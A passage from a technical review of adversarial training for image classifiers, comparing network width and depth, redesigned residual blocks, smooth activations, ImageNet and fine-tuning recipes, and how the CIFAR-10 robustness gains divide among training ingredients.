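*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) measures clean accuracy separately from perturbation stability, which is the share of images whose prediction stays the same under every allowed change, whether or not it is correct. With the TRADES weight fixed, wider networks had higher clean accuracy but lower stability, so they may need a heavier penalty on unstable predictions.

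| Network | TRADES weight | Clean | Stable | Robust (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-5 | 6 (usual value) | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| WRN-34-10 | 6 (usual value) | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 (best for this width) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 (best for this width) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At the usual weight, doubling the width gained nothing. With the weight tuned for each network, it gained 0.82 points.

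Results under other attacks weaken this conclusion. Under an attack on the margin between class scores, the wider network led by 0.88 points even at the usual weight. Raising its weight to 18 added only 0.55 points, compared with about two points under PGD. The heavier penalty therefore seems to protect mainly against PGD on the cross-entropy. The advice also matters less when data is plentiful. With a million generated images, Wang, Pang and colleagues found almost the same robust accuracy at every weight from 3 to 8.

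### Deep and narrow networks

Huang, Lu and colleagues searched for a rule that sets depth and width together. They trained 343 networks with different numbers of blocks per stage and 512 with different widths, using TRADES for 100 epochs. The most robust networks again had a small last stage. On average, the numbers of blocks in their three stages were in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, and the widths were in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1.

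Depth had a rank correlation of 0.56 with robust accuracy, so the deeper of two networks was the more robust in roughly 78% of pairs. For width the correlation was 0.22, so the wider network was the more robust in roughly 61% of pairs. The paper concludes that more blocks or channels do not automatically help and finds no substantial correlation between network size and robustness, which understates the effect of depth.

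The group then varied the balance between depth and width while holding computation fixed. Robustness peaked when the ratio of total blocks to the sum of the three width factors was about 7:3, and fell quickly beyond that. WRN-70-16 has 33 blocks and width factors that sum to 48, so it is much too wide by this rule. The smallest network built to the rule was more robust than WRN-70-16 and used an eighth of the computation.

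Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, reached a similar rule from a different starting point. They trained networks on ImageNet with a one-step attack, held the size at about 26 million parameters and varied the number of stages from three to six. Their measure of shape is the number of channels divided by the number of blocks, averaged over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. We can compute the same ratio for the CIFAR-10 networks from their published dimensions:

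| Network | Channels per block |
|---|---|
| WRN-34-R | 96 |
| WRN-28-10 | 60 |
| WRN-70-16 | 35 |
| WRN-82-8 | 15 |
| Wide ResNets scaled by the 7 : 3 rule | 11 to 12 |

The 7:3 rule, found on small images with ten-step training, falls within the range found on ImageNet. In DeepMind's grid, each doubling of the parameters helped more when it came from depth than from width. Three studies with different datasets and recipes therefore favour networks that are deeper and narrower than the usual Wide ResNets.

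The studies also agree on a small last stage, but their agreement is less independent here, because Peng and colleagues left that stage out of their ratio on the grounds that earlier work had recommended shrinking it. WRN-34-R has the recommended small last stage but not the recommended depth, which may be why a network built to the 7:3 rule matched it with about a quarter of the parameters and computation.

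Later record-holding models provide only weak support. Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8 is much narrower than WRN-70-16, but it was also trained differently, and the leading vision transformer has no such stages.

### Redesigned blocks

The other half of the study by Huang, Lu and colleagues concerns the inside of each block. They started from WRN-70-16 and added four changes in turn, keeping depth and computation constant and the number of parameters almost constant.

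1. A bottleneck block replaces the two convolutions with three. The first and last only mix channels, and the middle one looks at neighbouring positions.
2. Aggregated convolution splits the middle layer into four parallel groups of channels.
3. Hierarchical convolution divides the channels into eight parts and passes the output of each part on to the next.
4. Residual squeeze-and-excitation computes a weight for each channel from the whole image, rescales the channel by it and adds the result to the original signal.

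The scores below come from a 40-step attack on the margin between class scores (CW-40) and from PGD-20.

| Block | CW-40 | Gain | PGD-20 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 54.52% | | 56.78% | |
| Bottleneck | 55.07% | 0.55 | 57.49% | 0.71 |
| With aggregated convolution | 55.53% | 0.46 | 57.50% | 0.01 |
| With hierarchical convolution | 56.94% | 1.41 | 59.48% | 1.98 |
| With residual squeeze-and-excitation | 57.78% | 0.84 | 60.48% | 1.00 |

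Hierarchical convolution contributed most and aggregated convolution least, but the order matters. Adding aggregated convolution to the basic block lowered robustness. The bottleneck block did better than the basic one only in larger networks.

Applying the activation before each convolution instead of after it substantially improved the basic block. Batch normalisation scored 51.43% under AutoAttack, against 49.34% for instance normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. Filters larger than 3 by 3 had no general benefit on images of this size.

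The results for squeeze-and-excitation are more mixed. The standard form, which multiplies each channel by a weight between 0 and 1, lowered the bottleneck network's CW-40 score by 0.55 points. The residual form, which adds the original signal back, raised it by 0.88 points. This addition makes the multiplier a number between 1 and 2, so the block can't switch a channel off.

On ImageNet, however, Peng and colleagues found that the standard form raised the PGD-10 accuracy of ResNet-50 by 2.05 points. They attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio, which sets how far the block compresses its summary of the channels before computing the weights. They used a ratio of 4 on ImageNet, while the test that found harm used 16. But in their own tests on a Wide ResNet, the block lowered accuracy only at ratios above 32, so the ratio can explain only part of the disagreement.

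### How RobustResNet-A4 reached 61.10%

RobustResNet-A4 combines the new block with the 7:3 rule. It has 27, 28 and 13 blocks in its three stages and 147 million parameters, compared with 267 million for WRN-70-16. It needs slightly more computation, 39.4 billion operations per image against 38.8 billion, so the smaller parameter count saves memory but not training time.

In a much-quoted comparison, the network from Huang, Lu and colleagues scores 61.10% under AutoAttack, against the 60.07% that Rebuffi and colleagues reported for WRN-70-16. Both networks were trained only on CIFAR-10 images with closely similar recipes, which included CutMix, TRADES, weight averaging at a decay rate of 0.999 and batches of 512. But different groups trained them, and Huang, Lu and colleagues report no WRN-70-16 trained with their version of the recipe, so the 1.03-point lead is borderline evidence.

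The basic recipe gives a properly controlled comparison, with three runs of each network in the same code. The table lists it beside comparisons with published results. RobustResNet-A1, the smallest of the new networks, needs about as much computation as WRN-28-10.

| Recipe | Wide ResNet | RobustResNet | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, small networks | 51.66% (WRN-28-10) | 54.42% (A1) | 2.76 |
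| Basic, large networks | 52.80% (WRN-70-16) | 56.29% (A4) | 3.49 |
| CutMix and averaging, small | 57.50% (WRN-28-10) | 59.39% (A1) | 1.89 |
| CutMix and averaging, large | 60.07% (WRN-70-16) | 61.10% (A4) | 1.03 |
| 500,000 extra photographs, small | 62.80% (WRN-28-10) | 63.70% (A1) | 0.90 |

The new design clearly helps under the basic recipe, but its advantage shrinks as the training improves. Peng and colleagues found a gain of similar size with a modern recipe whose training data included images from a diffusion model. Their combined changes to shape, blocks and activation raised WRN-70-16 from 65.02% to 66.33%.

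The lead may be shrinking partly because the basic recipe uses a weight decay of 0.0002, which lowered the scores of Wide ResNets by two to four points in experiments by Pang and colleagues. That loss was larger with plain adversarial training than with TRADES, and so was the new design's lead. Under CW-40, A1 beat WRN-28-10 by 5.1 points with plain training and by 2.6 with TRADES. Training both networks with a weight decay of 0.0005 would show how much of the three-point lead comes from the architecture.

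The gains from the block and the scaling rule also overlap. Huang, Lu and colleagues credit the block alone with about 3 points under AutoAttack, the scaling rule alone with about 2.5 and the combination with about 3.5, an interaction of about −2 points. The overlap also appears under CW-40, where WRN-70-16 with the new block but its old shape reached 57.78% and A4 reached 57.90%. With the block in place, the new shape cut the parameter count by almost half but added no measurable robustness.

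The smaller A2 is stronger evidence for the design than A4. It matched the published WRN-70-16 with a score of 60.00%, using 39 million parameters and just over a quarter of the computation. That reduction in computation would still be large if A2's score were off by a percentage point, whereas A4's improvement in accuracy is small and uncertain.

### Other network families

Pang and colleagues trained several families with their default recipe. (The paper's parameter counts appear to be sizes in megabytes, at four bytes per parameter. The table divides them by four.)

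| Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 82.52% | 48.51% |
| SENet-18 | 11 million | 82.20% | 48.72% |
| GoogLeNet | 6 million | 83.97% | 48.73% |
| DPN-26 | 12 million | 83.67% | 48.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7 million | 85.38% | 51.58% |
| WRN-34-10 | 48 million | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Four of the six networks are within 0.25 points of one another, which is noise. SENet-18 is roughly ResNet-18 with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, so the standard form of that block made no difference here.

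DenseNet-121 beats ResNet-18 by three points with fewer parameters, and comes within 0.61 points of a Wide ResNet almost seven times its size. Each of its layers receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the same stage, so the network can be very deep while each layer adds only a few channels. Its results are consistent with the preference for deep, narrow networks, but its dense connections could also explain them. Its parameter count somewhat understates the computation it needs, since DenseNets can be slow to run.

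Shrinking the last stage helped less outside Wide ResNets. Huang, Wang and colleagues measured gains of 0.81 points on VGG-11, an older network without shortcut connections, and 0.20 points on DenseNet-121.

*RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that architecture studies rarely hold network capacity constant, and compares components at fixed parameter budgets. Fixing the parameter count is still not enough, as WRN-34-R shows, because two networks with the same number of parameters can differ twofold in computation.

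### ReLU or a smooth activation?

An activation function transforms each number z between layers. ReLU outputs max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Three common alternatives have no such jump:

- Softplus: log(1 + eᶻ)
- SiLU: z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)
- GELU: z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) argued in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that the abrupt change in ReLU's slope at zero weakens adversarial training, because the gradient at one point then poorly predicts the loss a short step away. A smooth activation should therefore produce harder training examples and better weight updates.

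To test whether ReLU's abrupt change in slope weakens adversarial training, "Smooth Adversarial Training" kept ReLU for computing the network's output and used a smooth function's slope only for the gradients. This alone raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by about four points. Replacing ReLU completely raised it from 33.0% to 42.3% and raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Peng and colleagues later found smaller gains in robust accuracy on the same type of network, 3.48 points for SiLU and 2.53 for GELU under PGD-10.

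The CIFAR-10 results are far less impressive. The first five rows are AutoAttack scores from Pang and colleagues, and the last two are AA+MT scores from Gowal and colleagues.

| Network and training | Smooth function | ReLU | Smooth | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES | Softplus | 49.06% | 50.51% | +1.45 |
| WRN-34-10, plain | Softplus | 52.19% | 52.70% | +0.51 |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES | Softplus | 53.80% | 53.88% | +0.08 |
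| WRN-34-20, plain | Softplus | 53.26% | 53.64% | +0.38 |
| WRN-34-20, TRADES | Softplus | 54.39% | 54.21% | −0.18 |
| WRN-28-10, plain | SiLU | 50.80% | 51.40% | +0.60 |
| WRN-28-10, extra photographs | SiLU | 58.41% | 59.54% | +1.13 |

Softplus helped the small network and made no clear difference to the wide ones. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind found that SiLU helped, but they found no benefit from smoothness in general. GELU, which is also smooth, scored 1.37 points below ReLU on ResNet-18 under PGD-10. Pang and colleagues suggest that functions with negative outputs do worse on CIFAR-10, but SiLU has negative outputs too and still helped in DeepMind's experiments. Several of the functions on which Pang and colleagues base their suggestion were also trained with a tenth of the usual weight decay, because they trained badly with more.

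Weight decay probably explains some of the inconsistency. Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned it separately for each activation and found that smooth functions work well only if the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation are exempt from it. A likely reason is that SiLU and GELU are almost linear near zero, so if weight decay shrinks their inputs, the network loses some of its ability to represent complicated functions. Shrinking the input to ReLU only shrinks its output by the same factor.

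Even with tuned weight decay, ReLU matched or beat the smooth functions in most tests with the basic recipe, but SiLU did better than ReLU under the longer recipe with weight averaging. This suggests a second explanation, that smooth activations mainly make attacked training images easier to fit. Better fitting should help when the network has trouble fitting its training data, as with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It should help little when a wide network already memorises 50,000 images, and somewhat more when extra data or a better recipe limits overfitting.

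This account fits most of the results and extends the suggestion of Pang and colleagues that smoothness matters most when capacity is limited, but the evidence for it is thin. The gain from Softplus with TRADES is 1.37 points larger on ResNet-18 than on WRN-34-10, barely above the noise threshold for an interaction. The gain from SiLU is only 0.53 points larger with extra photographs than without, well below that threshold. A decisive experiment would train small and large networks with ReLU and SiLU, with and without extra data, and exempt batch normalisation from weight decay throughout.

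## Ablations on ImageNet and with pretrained models

Smooth activations improved robustness far more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so other CIFAR-10 results may not transfer either. ImageNet studies train on 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, usually resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 4/255. Training takes a lot of compute, so the attack used during training usually has only one to three steps. Unless stated otherwise, robust accuracy on ImageNet means accuracy under AutoAttack at this limit.

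The usual ImageNet test uses 5,000 images, half as many as the CIFAR-10 test. If training runs vary as much as they do on CIFAR-10, a difference between two single runs must reach about 1.1 to 1.4 points to be evidence of a real effect. This threshold applies to the recipe ablations because they give one score per setting.

### Removing standard tricks from transformers

Ordinary training of vision transformers relies on heavy augmentation, typically a combination of RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and Random Erasing (which blanks a random rectangle). *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) showed that this recipe works badly in adversarial training. The authors trained XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters, from random weights with a one-step attack, and modified the recipe with each change added to the previous ones.

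| Recipe | Clean | Robust | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% | |
| Warm-up of the perturbation limit | 71.98% | 29.36% | 0.66 |
| Light augmentation (crops, flips, colour changes) | 71.70% | 38.78% | 9.42 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% | 3.00 |

Dropping the heavy augmentation produced most of the 13-point gain and barely reduced clean accuracy. The gain from warm-up is within noise here, although a longer warm-up had added 4.40 points under APGD-CE with a much smaller network and 100 of the ImageNet classes.

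The group chose the light augmentation after testing all sixteen combinations of the four heavy methods on that smaller setup. Using none of them and using Random Erasing alone tied for the best result, at 39.22%. MixUp alone reached 38.56%, RandAugment alone 37.64%, and all four together 35.38%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that attacked images are already hard to fit, so heavy augmentation uses up capacity without improving generalisation.

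The benefit of the light recipe depends on the network. It added 5.20 points to DeiT-S, a standard small vision transformer, but only 0.64 to PoolFormer-M12, which kept the lower weight decay because training collapsed at 0.5. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, failed to train with the standard recipe and reached 44.44% with the light one. In ordinary training, the light recipe lowered the clean accuracy of all four networks by 1.1 to 2.2 points.

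*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) also reports gains that depend on the network. In ten-epoch runs, its changes to training added 5.81 points for the transformer ViT-B but only 0.70 for Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within local windows.

### Starting from clean weights

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, reached the opposite conclusion about augmentation when they started adversarial training from networks already trained on unaltered ImageNet images. They also tested replacing the usual input layer, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a convolutional stem, which applies a few small, overlapping convolutions.

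The table shows robust accuracy as each change is added, from left to right. Isotropic ConvNeXt is a hybrid that uses convolutions but keeps the same resolution in every block, as a vision transformer does.

| Network | Random weights, crops only | Clean pretrained weights | Heavy augmentation | 300 epochs instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
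| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting from clean pretrained weights added 4.5 to 9.9 points without any new images. The weights can't have passed on robustness, because networks trained only on clean images have almost none at this limit. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) likewise found that clean pretraining does not make a network robust by itself. The weights probably supply useful features and a stable start instead. Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection, which is about ten times larger, changed the final score by only −0.4 to +0.2 points. However, the pretrained networks trained for longer in total, and the table includes no randomly initialized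 network trained with the same total computation.

Heavy augmentation then added about five points to ConvNeXt-T and nothing to the other networks. Both groups found that ConvNeXt-T fails to train with heavy augmentation from random weights, so whether the augmentation helps this network depends on the starting weights. Singh and colleagues also tested the light augmentation of Debenedetti and colleagues from clean weights. On ConvNeXt-T with the stem, robust accuracy was 42.2% with crops only, 45.3% with light augmentation and 47.5% with heavy augmentation. On ViT-S with the stem, the three scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

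Longer training helped every network, especially the two types with constant resolution. Singh and colleagues argue that these networks need more time to benefit from heavy augmentation. But they report no long run with light augmentation, so longer training may help by itself.

With the final recipe, the stem adds 0.9 points to ConvNeXt-T and 4.1 to ViT-S. It helps much more against attacks not used in training, raising ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4% under a Euclidean limit. The pretrained networks with the stem had received up to 100 extra epochs of ordinary training, but this does not explain the gain, since the stem added 11.3 points under the Euclidean limit even when training started from random weights.

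### Weight decay and other settings

The two studies also disagree about weight decay. Singh and colleagues varied it with clean starting weights and heavy augmentation.

| Network, with convolutional stem | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.0% | 44.0% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 47.2% | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The weight decay that gained three points for XCiT-S12 lowers these networks' scores by 7 and 20 points, probably because strong decay erases the pretrained weights. With their learning rate and batch size, a decay of 0.5 would by itself shrink the starting weights to about a hundred-thousandth of their size over 50 epochs, while 0.05 would leave about a third. A network that starts from random weights has no pretraining to erase. The studies also used different augmentation, so confirming this explanation would require a run with high decay, heavy augmentation and random weights,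 using a network that can train under those conditions.

Other settings mattered less. Label smoothing changed the scores by at most 0.2 points, and Singh and colleagues saw little or no effect from weight averaging. A second attack step during training added 1.1 points to ConvNeXt-T with the stem. A third added 0.7, but only 0.14 on the larger ConvNeXt-B.

More steps can still be essential for some networks. XCiT-L12, with 104 million parameters, scored 43.78% after one-step training and 47.60% after two-step training. A weak test such as PGD-10 would have hidden the problem, because under it the one-step XCiT-L12 beat the smaller XCiT-M12 by 0.72 points. Under the stronger APGD-CE, it was 1.44 points behind.

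Even the test resolution affects the score. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels per side raised the score of ConvNeXt-B with the stem from 56.1% to 57.3%, although the attacker could change 31% more values.

### Transformers against convolutional networks

Early comparisons suggested that transformers are inherently more robust than convolutional networks. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, the small transformer ViT-S/16 kept 55.4% accuracy under changes of at most 0.001 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, while no convolutional network exceeded 30.0%. These networks were not adversarially trained, and they differed in training data and recipe.

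Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size, and trained both for 100 epochs. After ordinary training, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8% at the same tiny limit, and both scored zero at 4/255. After adversarial training with a one-step attack, DeiT-S scored 35.50% and ResNet-50 scored 26.41%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU with GELU, the activation that DeiT-S uses, raised its score to 35.51% and closed the gap.

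This shows that the activation explained the nine-point gap, but the two recipes still differed. ResNet-50 collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, AdamW, and became unstable with its augmentation. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD-100 when Bai and colleagues trained it with ResNet-50's recipe. They therefore trained each network with a recipe that suited it, though neither recipe was the best available. Debenedetti and colleagues later raised DeiT-S to 37.90%, and Singh and colleagues raised the same architecture, under the name ViT-S, to 44.04%. Changes in the recipe alone thus improved on Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S result by 8.5 points, almost as much as the original gap between the architectures.

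The training recipe can also reverse the ranking of architectures, and in the cumulative table of Singh and colleagues the winner depends on where the ablation stops. With the stem added to both models, ViT-S trails ConvNeXt-T by 3.2 points when both start from random weights, leads by 2.1 when both start from clean weights, and trails by 3.5 once heavy augmentation is added.

With the full recipe, the result depends on the attack. These networks all have a convolutional stem.

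| Size and training | ViT, per pixel value | ConvNeXt, per pixel value | ViT, Euclidean | ConvNeXt, Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 300 epochs | 48.08% | 49.46% | 50.40% | 48.42% |
| Medium, 50 epochs | 48.80% | 52.42% | 50.56% | 50.88% |
| Large, 250 epochs | 54.66% | 56.14% | 56.30% | 49.12% |

ConvNeXt is more robust than the transformer at every size against the kind of attack used in training, although the medium ConvNeXt has 27% more parameters than the medium transformer. The large transformer leads by seven points against attacks with a Euclidean limit, which were not used to train either network.

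Transformers with local windows do about as well as ConvNeXt. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) trained both for 300 epochs with a three-step attack, and when Singh and colleagues tested these models, Swin-B scored 56.16% and ConvNeXt-B 55.82%. Comparisons across published models remain unreliable because their training setups differ. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) notes that ResNet-101 in that collection was trained on a shorter schedule with SGD, while ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L were trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and stronger augmentation.

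### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Many users adapt a pretrained network to their own small dataset. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers this case with six datasets of 1,020 to 6,922 training images each: Caltech101 (general objects), aircraft, flowers, pets, cars and satellite views of land use. Its 1,440 configurations combine each dataset with 40 pretrained networks, two losses (plain and TRADES) and three fine-tuning protocols.

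The networks have 5 to 90 million parameters and include convolutional, attention-based and hybrid designs. Most were pretrained on labelled ImageNet images. Others were pretrained on unlabelled images, on captioned images, on captioned images and then labelled ones, or with adversarial training on ImageNet. Two of the three protocols update all parameters, one for 50 epochs and the other for five. The third updates only the final layer for 50 epochs (linear probing).

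Each configuration's sum score adds five accuracies (on clean images, on distorted images and under three kinds of attack) for each of the six datasets, so dividing it by 30 gives an average accuracy. The tests apparently rotate through AutoAttack's four attacks, using only one per image, which would make them easier than standard AutoAttack.

To separate the effects, the study uses Welch's analysis of variance, which tests whether groups have different average ranks without assuming equal spread. A nested version tests, for example, whether the effect of the loss differs between small and large networks. The analysis separates the effects of the loss and the protocol best, because every network appears with every combination of the two. The effects of architecture, size and pretraining are harder to separate, because each network has a fixed combination of them. For instance, all the hybrids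 learned from labels, and all the networks pretrained only on captions are large.

The fine-tuning protocol mattered most. The best configuration averaged 66% with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning and 26% with five. The best configuration under linear probing averaged 30%. The datasets are so small that five epochs, with batches of about 1,000 images, meant only about five parameter updates on the flowers dataset and 35 on the cars dataset.

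The choice of pretrained network came next. The following averages, calculated from the published sum scores, are for full fine-tuning over 50 epochs with the TRADES loss.

| Pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, full ImageNet collection | 66.0% | 30.7% |
| Captions, two billion web images | 64.7% | 42.8% |
| Labels, full collection, then the 1,000-class set | 56.7% | 25.9% |
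| Adversarial training, 1,000-class set | 55.4% | 30.9% |
| Labels, 1,000-class set | 54.7% | 41.7% |
| Captions, then labels | 48.8% | 50.8% |

Pretraining changes ConvNeXt-B's average over six datasets by up to 17 points and ViT-B's by up to 25. Its effect depends on the architecture. Pretraining on the full collection instead of the 1,000-class set raises ConvNeXt-B's average by 11 points and lowers ViT-B's by 11. These results come from a single fine-tuning run per dataset, but random variation is unlikely to explain a 22-point difference between the architectures when it is averaged over six datasets.

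ConvNeXt-B leads in five of the six rows, which supports the study's conclusion that convolutional networks do better in this setting. Attention probably does not fully explain ViT-B's weakness, because Swin-B also uses attention and averaged 60.2% after pretraining on the full collection and then the 1,000-class set, compared with 56.7% for ConvNeXt-B. Swin and ConvNeXt both lower the resolution in stages, which may matter more than the choice between attention and convolution.

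Larger networks usually did better, but the gain depended on pretraining. With the TRADES loss, ConvNeXt-B beat the smaller ConvNeXt-T by 15.7 points after pretraining on the full collection, but by only 2.7 after pretraining on the 1,000-class set. The comparison may understate the benefit of size, because every configuration had 140 minutes for tuning, which left time to test fewer settings on larger networks.

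TRADES had the higher sum score for 34 of the 40 networks under full 50-epoch fine-tuning, with a median lead of 6.6 points in average accuracy. This is much more than its one-to-two-point lead on CIFAR-10, but the measures differ. Part of the lead may come from accuracy on clean and distorted images, because two of the five tests involve no attack and the study fixed the TRADES weight β at 1, which emphasizes clean images more than the usual value of 6.

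### When robust pretraining helps

Networks with adversarial pretraining took the top four places after five epochs of fine-tuning and the top three in linear probing. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best of them ranked ninth. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged and brief fine-tuning can't change them much, so neither can make fragile features robust. Longer fine-tuning can make them robust, so the quality of the original features matters more.

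Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, also found that methods that update few parameters need a robust pretrained network. With an ordinary pretrained network, these methods lost much of their robustness or failed entirely, even when fine-tuning used adversarial images. With a robust one, linear probing beat full fine-tuning on some datasets. Hua and colleagues then initialized the final layer for full fine-tuning with the one learned by linear probing, to preserve more of the robustness from pretraining.

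*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends changing the loss between robust pretraining and fine-tuning. Among the robustly pretrained networks, a configuration with a changed loss came first on five of the six datasets. But all five of these networks had been pretrained with plain adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant using TRADES, and the result may only reflect the general advantage of TRADES. If changing and keeping the loss were equally good, changing it would win on at least five of the six datasets 11% of the time, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.041 suggests.

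### Larger networks and datasets

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised the ImageNet record for robust accuracy by 11.4 points to 71.0%, using a transformer with a billion parameters and more than a billion captioned web images. To save compute, they trained first on small images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack.

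They tested this schedule on the much smaller ViT-B/16, using only ImageNet and the PGD-20 attack. Halving the image width and height in the first phase cut computation by three-quarters and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using one, two or three attack steps in that phase made almost no difference (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%). The number of steps mattered more in the final phase, where the same choices gave 50.6%, 52.3% and 52.5%. Skipping the final phase reduced robust accuracy to 39.3%. Strong attacks therefore seem necessary only near the end of training, at least in this recipe.

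Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, reached 71.54%, which they credit to scaling up both the generated images and the network. They report that oscillations in the loss led to overfitting until they changed the training strategy. Their 0.54-point lead over the earlier record is within noise, but the result shows that training with generated images can reach this level on ImageNet too.

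### Which effects carry over

The table sets the CIFAR-10 effects beside the closest comparisons on ImageNet, in points of robust accuracy.

| Change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | +2.4 (WRN-28-10 to WRN-46-20) | +6.7 (ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, with stem) |
| More attack steps | +2.9 (four to ten) | +1.1 (one to two), +0.7 (two to three) |
| Longer training | −0.6 (200 to 400 epochs) | +2.0 to +5.7 (50 to 300 epochs) |
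| Weight averaging | +0.8 to +5.0 | Little or none |
| Heavier augmentation | +3.1 (CutMix, with averaging) | −9.4 (XCiT-S12, random weights); +5 (ConvNeXt-T, clean weights) |
| Higher weight decay | +0.1 or +5.8 (0.0001 to 0.0005) | +3.0 (random weights); −6.8 or −20.0 (clean weights), all from 0.05 to 0.5 |

Larger networks and stronger training attacks improve robustness both on ImageNet and with pretrained models, and TRADES keeps its advantage in most fine-tuning runs. Augmentation and weight decay can help in one setting and hurt in another, so their effects on CIFAR-10 poorly predict their effects with another dataset or initialization.

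Much of this pattern fits the explanation suggested for smooth activations, that wide networks memorise CIFAR-10 while small ones struggle to fit attacked ImageNet images. Small networks on ImageNet therefore need more training and an easier start before they can benefit from augmentation. Weight averaging may add little because the ImageNet recipes lower the learning rate smoothly towards zero, so the final parameters hardly differ from their recent average.

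## Dividing the total gain among the ingredients

Ingredients whose effects depend on the dataset and the starting weights don't contribute a fixed amount to the total gain. For CIFAR-10, however, the published scores are detailed enough to roughly divide the 20-point rise up to 2021 into three steps of similar size.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Published model of Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | |
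| Plain baseline of Gowal and colleagues | 50.80% | 6.76 |
| Their combined recipe on WRN-70-16, 2020 | 57.14% | 6.34 |
| The same with CutMix and generated images, 2021 | 64.20% | 7.06 |

The first step, a gain of 6.76 points, came from training the same method better. Both models use plain adversarial training, but the second uses early stopping, a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0002, and ten attack steps instead of seven. No experiment measured how much each change contributed. The other two steps are easier to divide because DeepMind tested most of their ingredients separately.

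### Adding up the 2020 gains

Gowal and colleagues trained their combined recipe on both WRN-34-20 and the larger network, and they also tested each change to the baseline separately. The table shows whether the separate effects add up to the measured result.

| Change, tested alone on the baseline | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | −2.11 | +1.11 |
| Weight averaging | +0.06 | +1.51 |
| SiLU activation | +0.75 | +0.60 |
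| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.47 | +2.11 |
| Batches of 512 instead of 128 | −1.54 | +0.88 |
| Sum | −0.37 | +6.21 |
| Predicted accuracy | 84.48% | 57.01% |
| Measured accuracy | 85.64% | 56.82% |

The prediction for robust accuracy is only 0.19 points too high. The prediction for clean accuracy is 1.16 points too low, but clean accuracy varied so much between baseline runs that little can be concluded from this error.

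Three of the five gains come from the best of several options: nine decay rates for averaging, five alternatives to ReLU, and three other batch sizes. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the gain. The two experiments also average over different numbers of epochs. The best decay rate, 0.9975, covers roughly the last 400 updates, which is about one epoch with batches of 128 and about four with the combined recipe's batches of 512. The closest tested match to those four epochs is a decay rate of 0.999, which covers 2.6 epochs with batches of 128. Using its gain of 1.41 points would lower the prediction to 56.91%.

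Noise matters more than either of these choices. The prediction equals the sum of five single-change scores minus four times the baseline, so it includes the noise in all of them. If every recipe varies between runs by 0.23 points, as the baseline did, the gap between prediction and measurement has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The interactions could therefore total anywhere from about −1.4 to +1.1 points. Individual interactions could also be larger and cancel out, since five ingredients form ten pairs.

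A second check with the extra photographs gives a similar result. On WRN-28-10, the separate effects are 1.04 points for TRADES, 0.73 for averaging, 1.13 for SiLU, 0.95 for the 3:7 ratio of original to extra images, 0.71 for the new selection of photographs and −0.54 for the cosine schedule. Adding these to the baseline gives a predicted score of 62.43%, and the combined model scored 62.76%.

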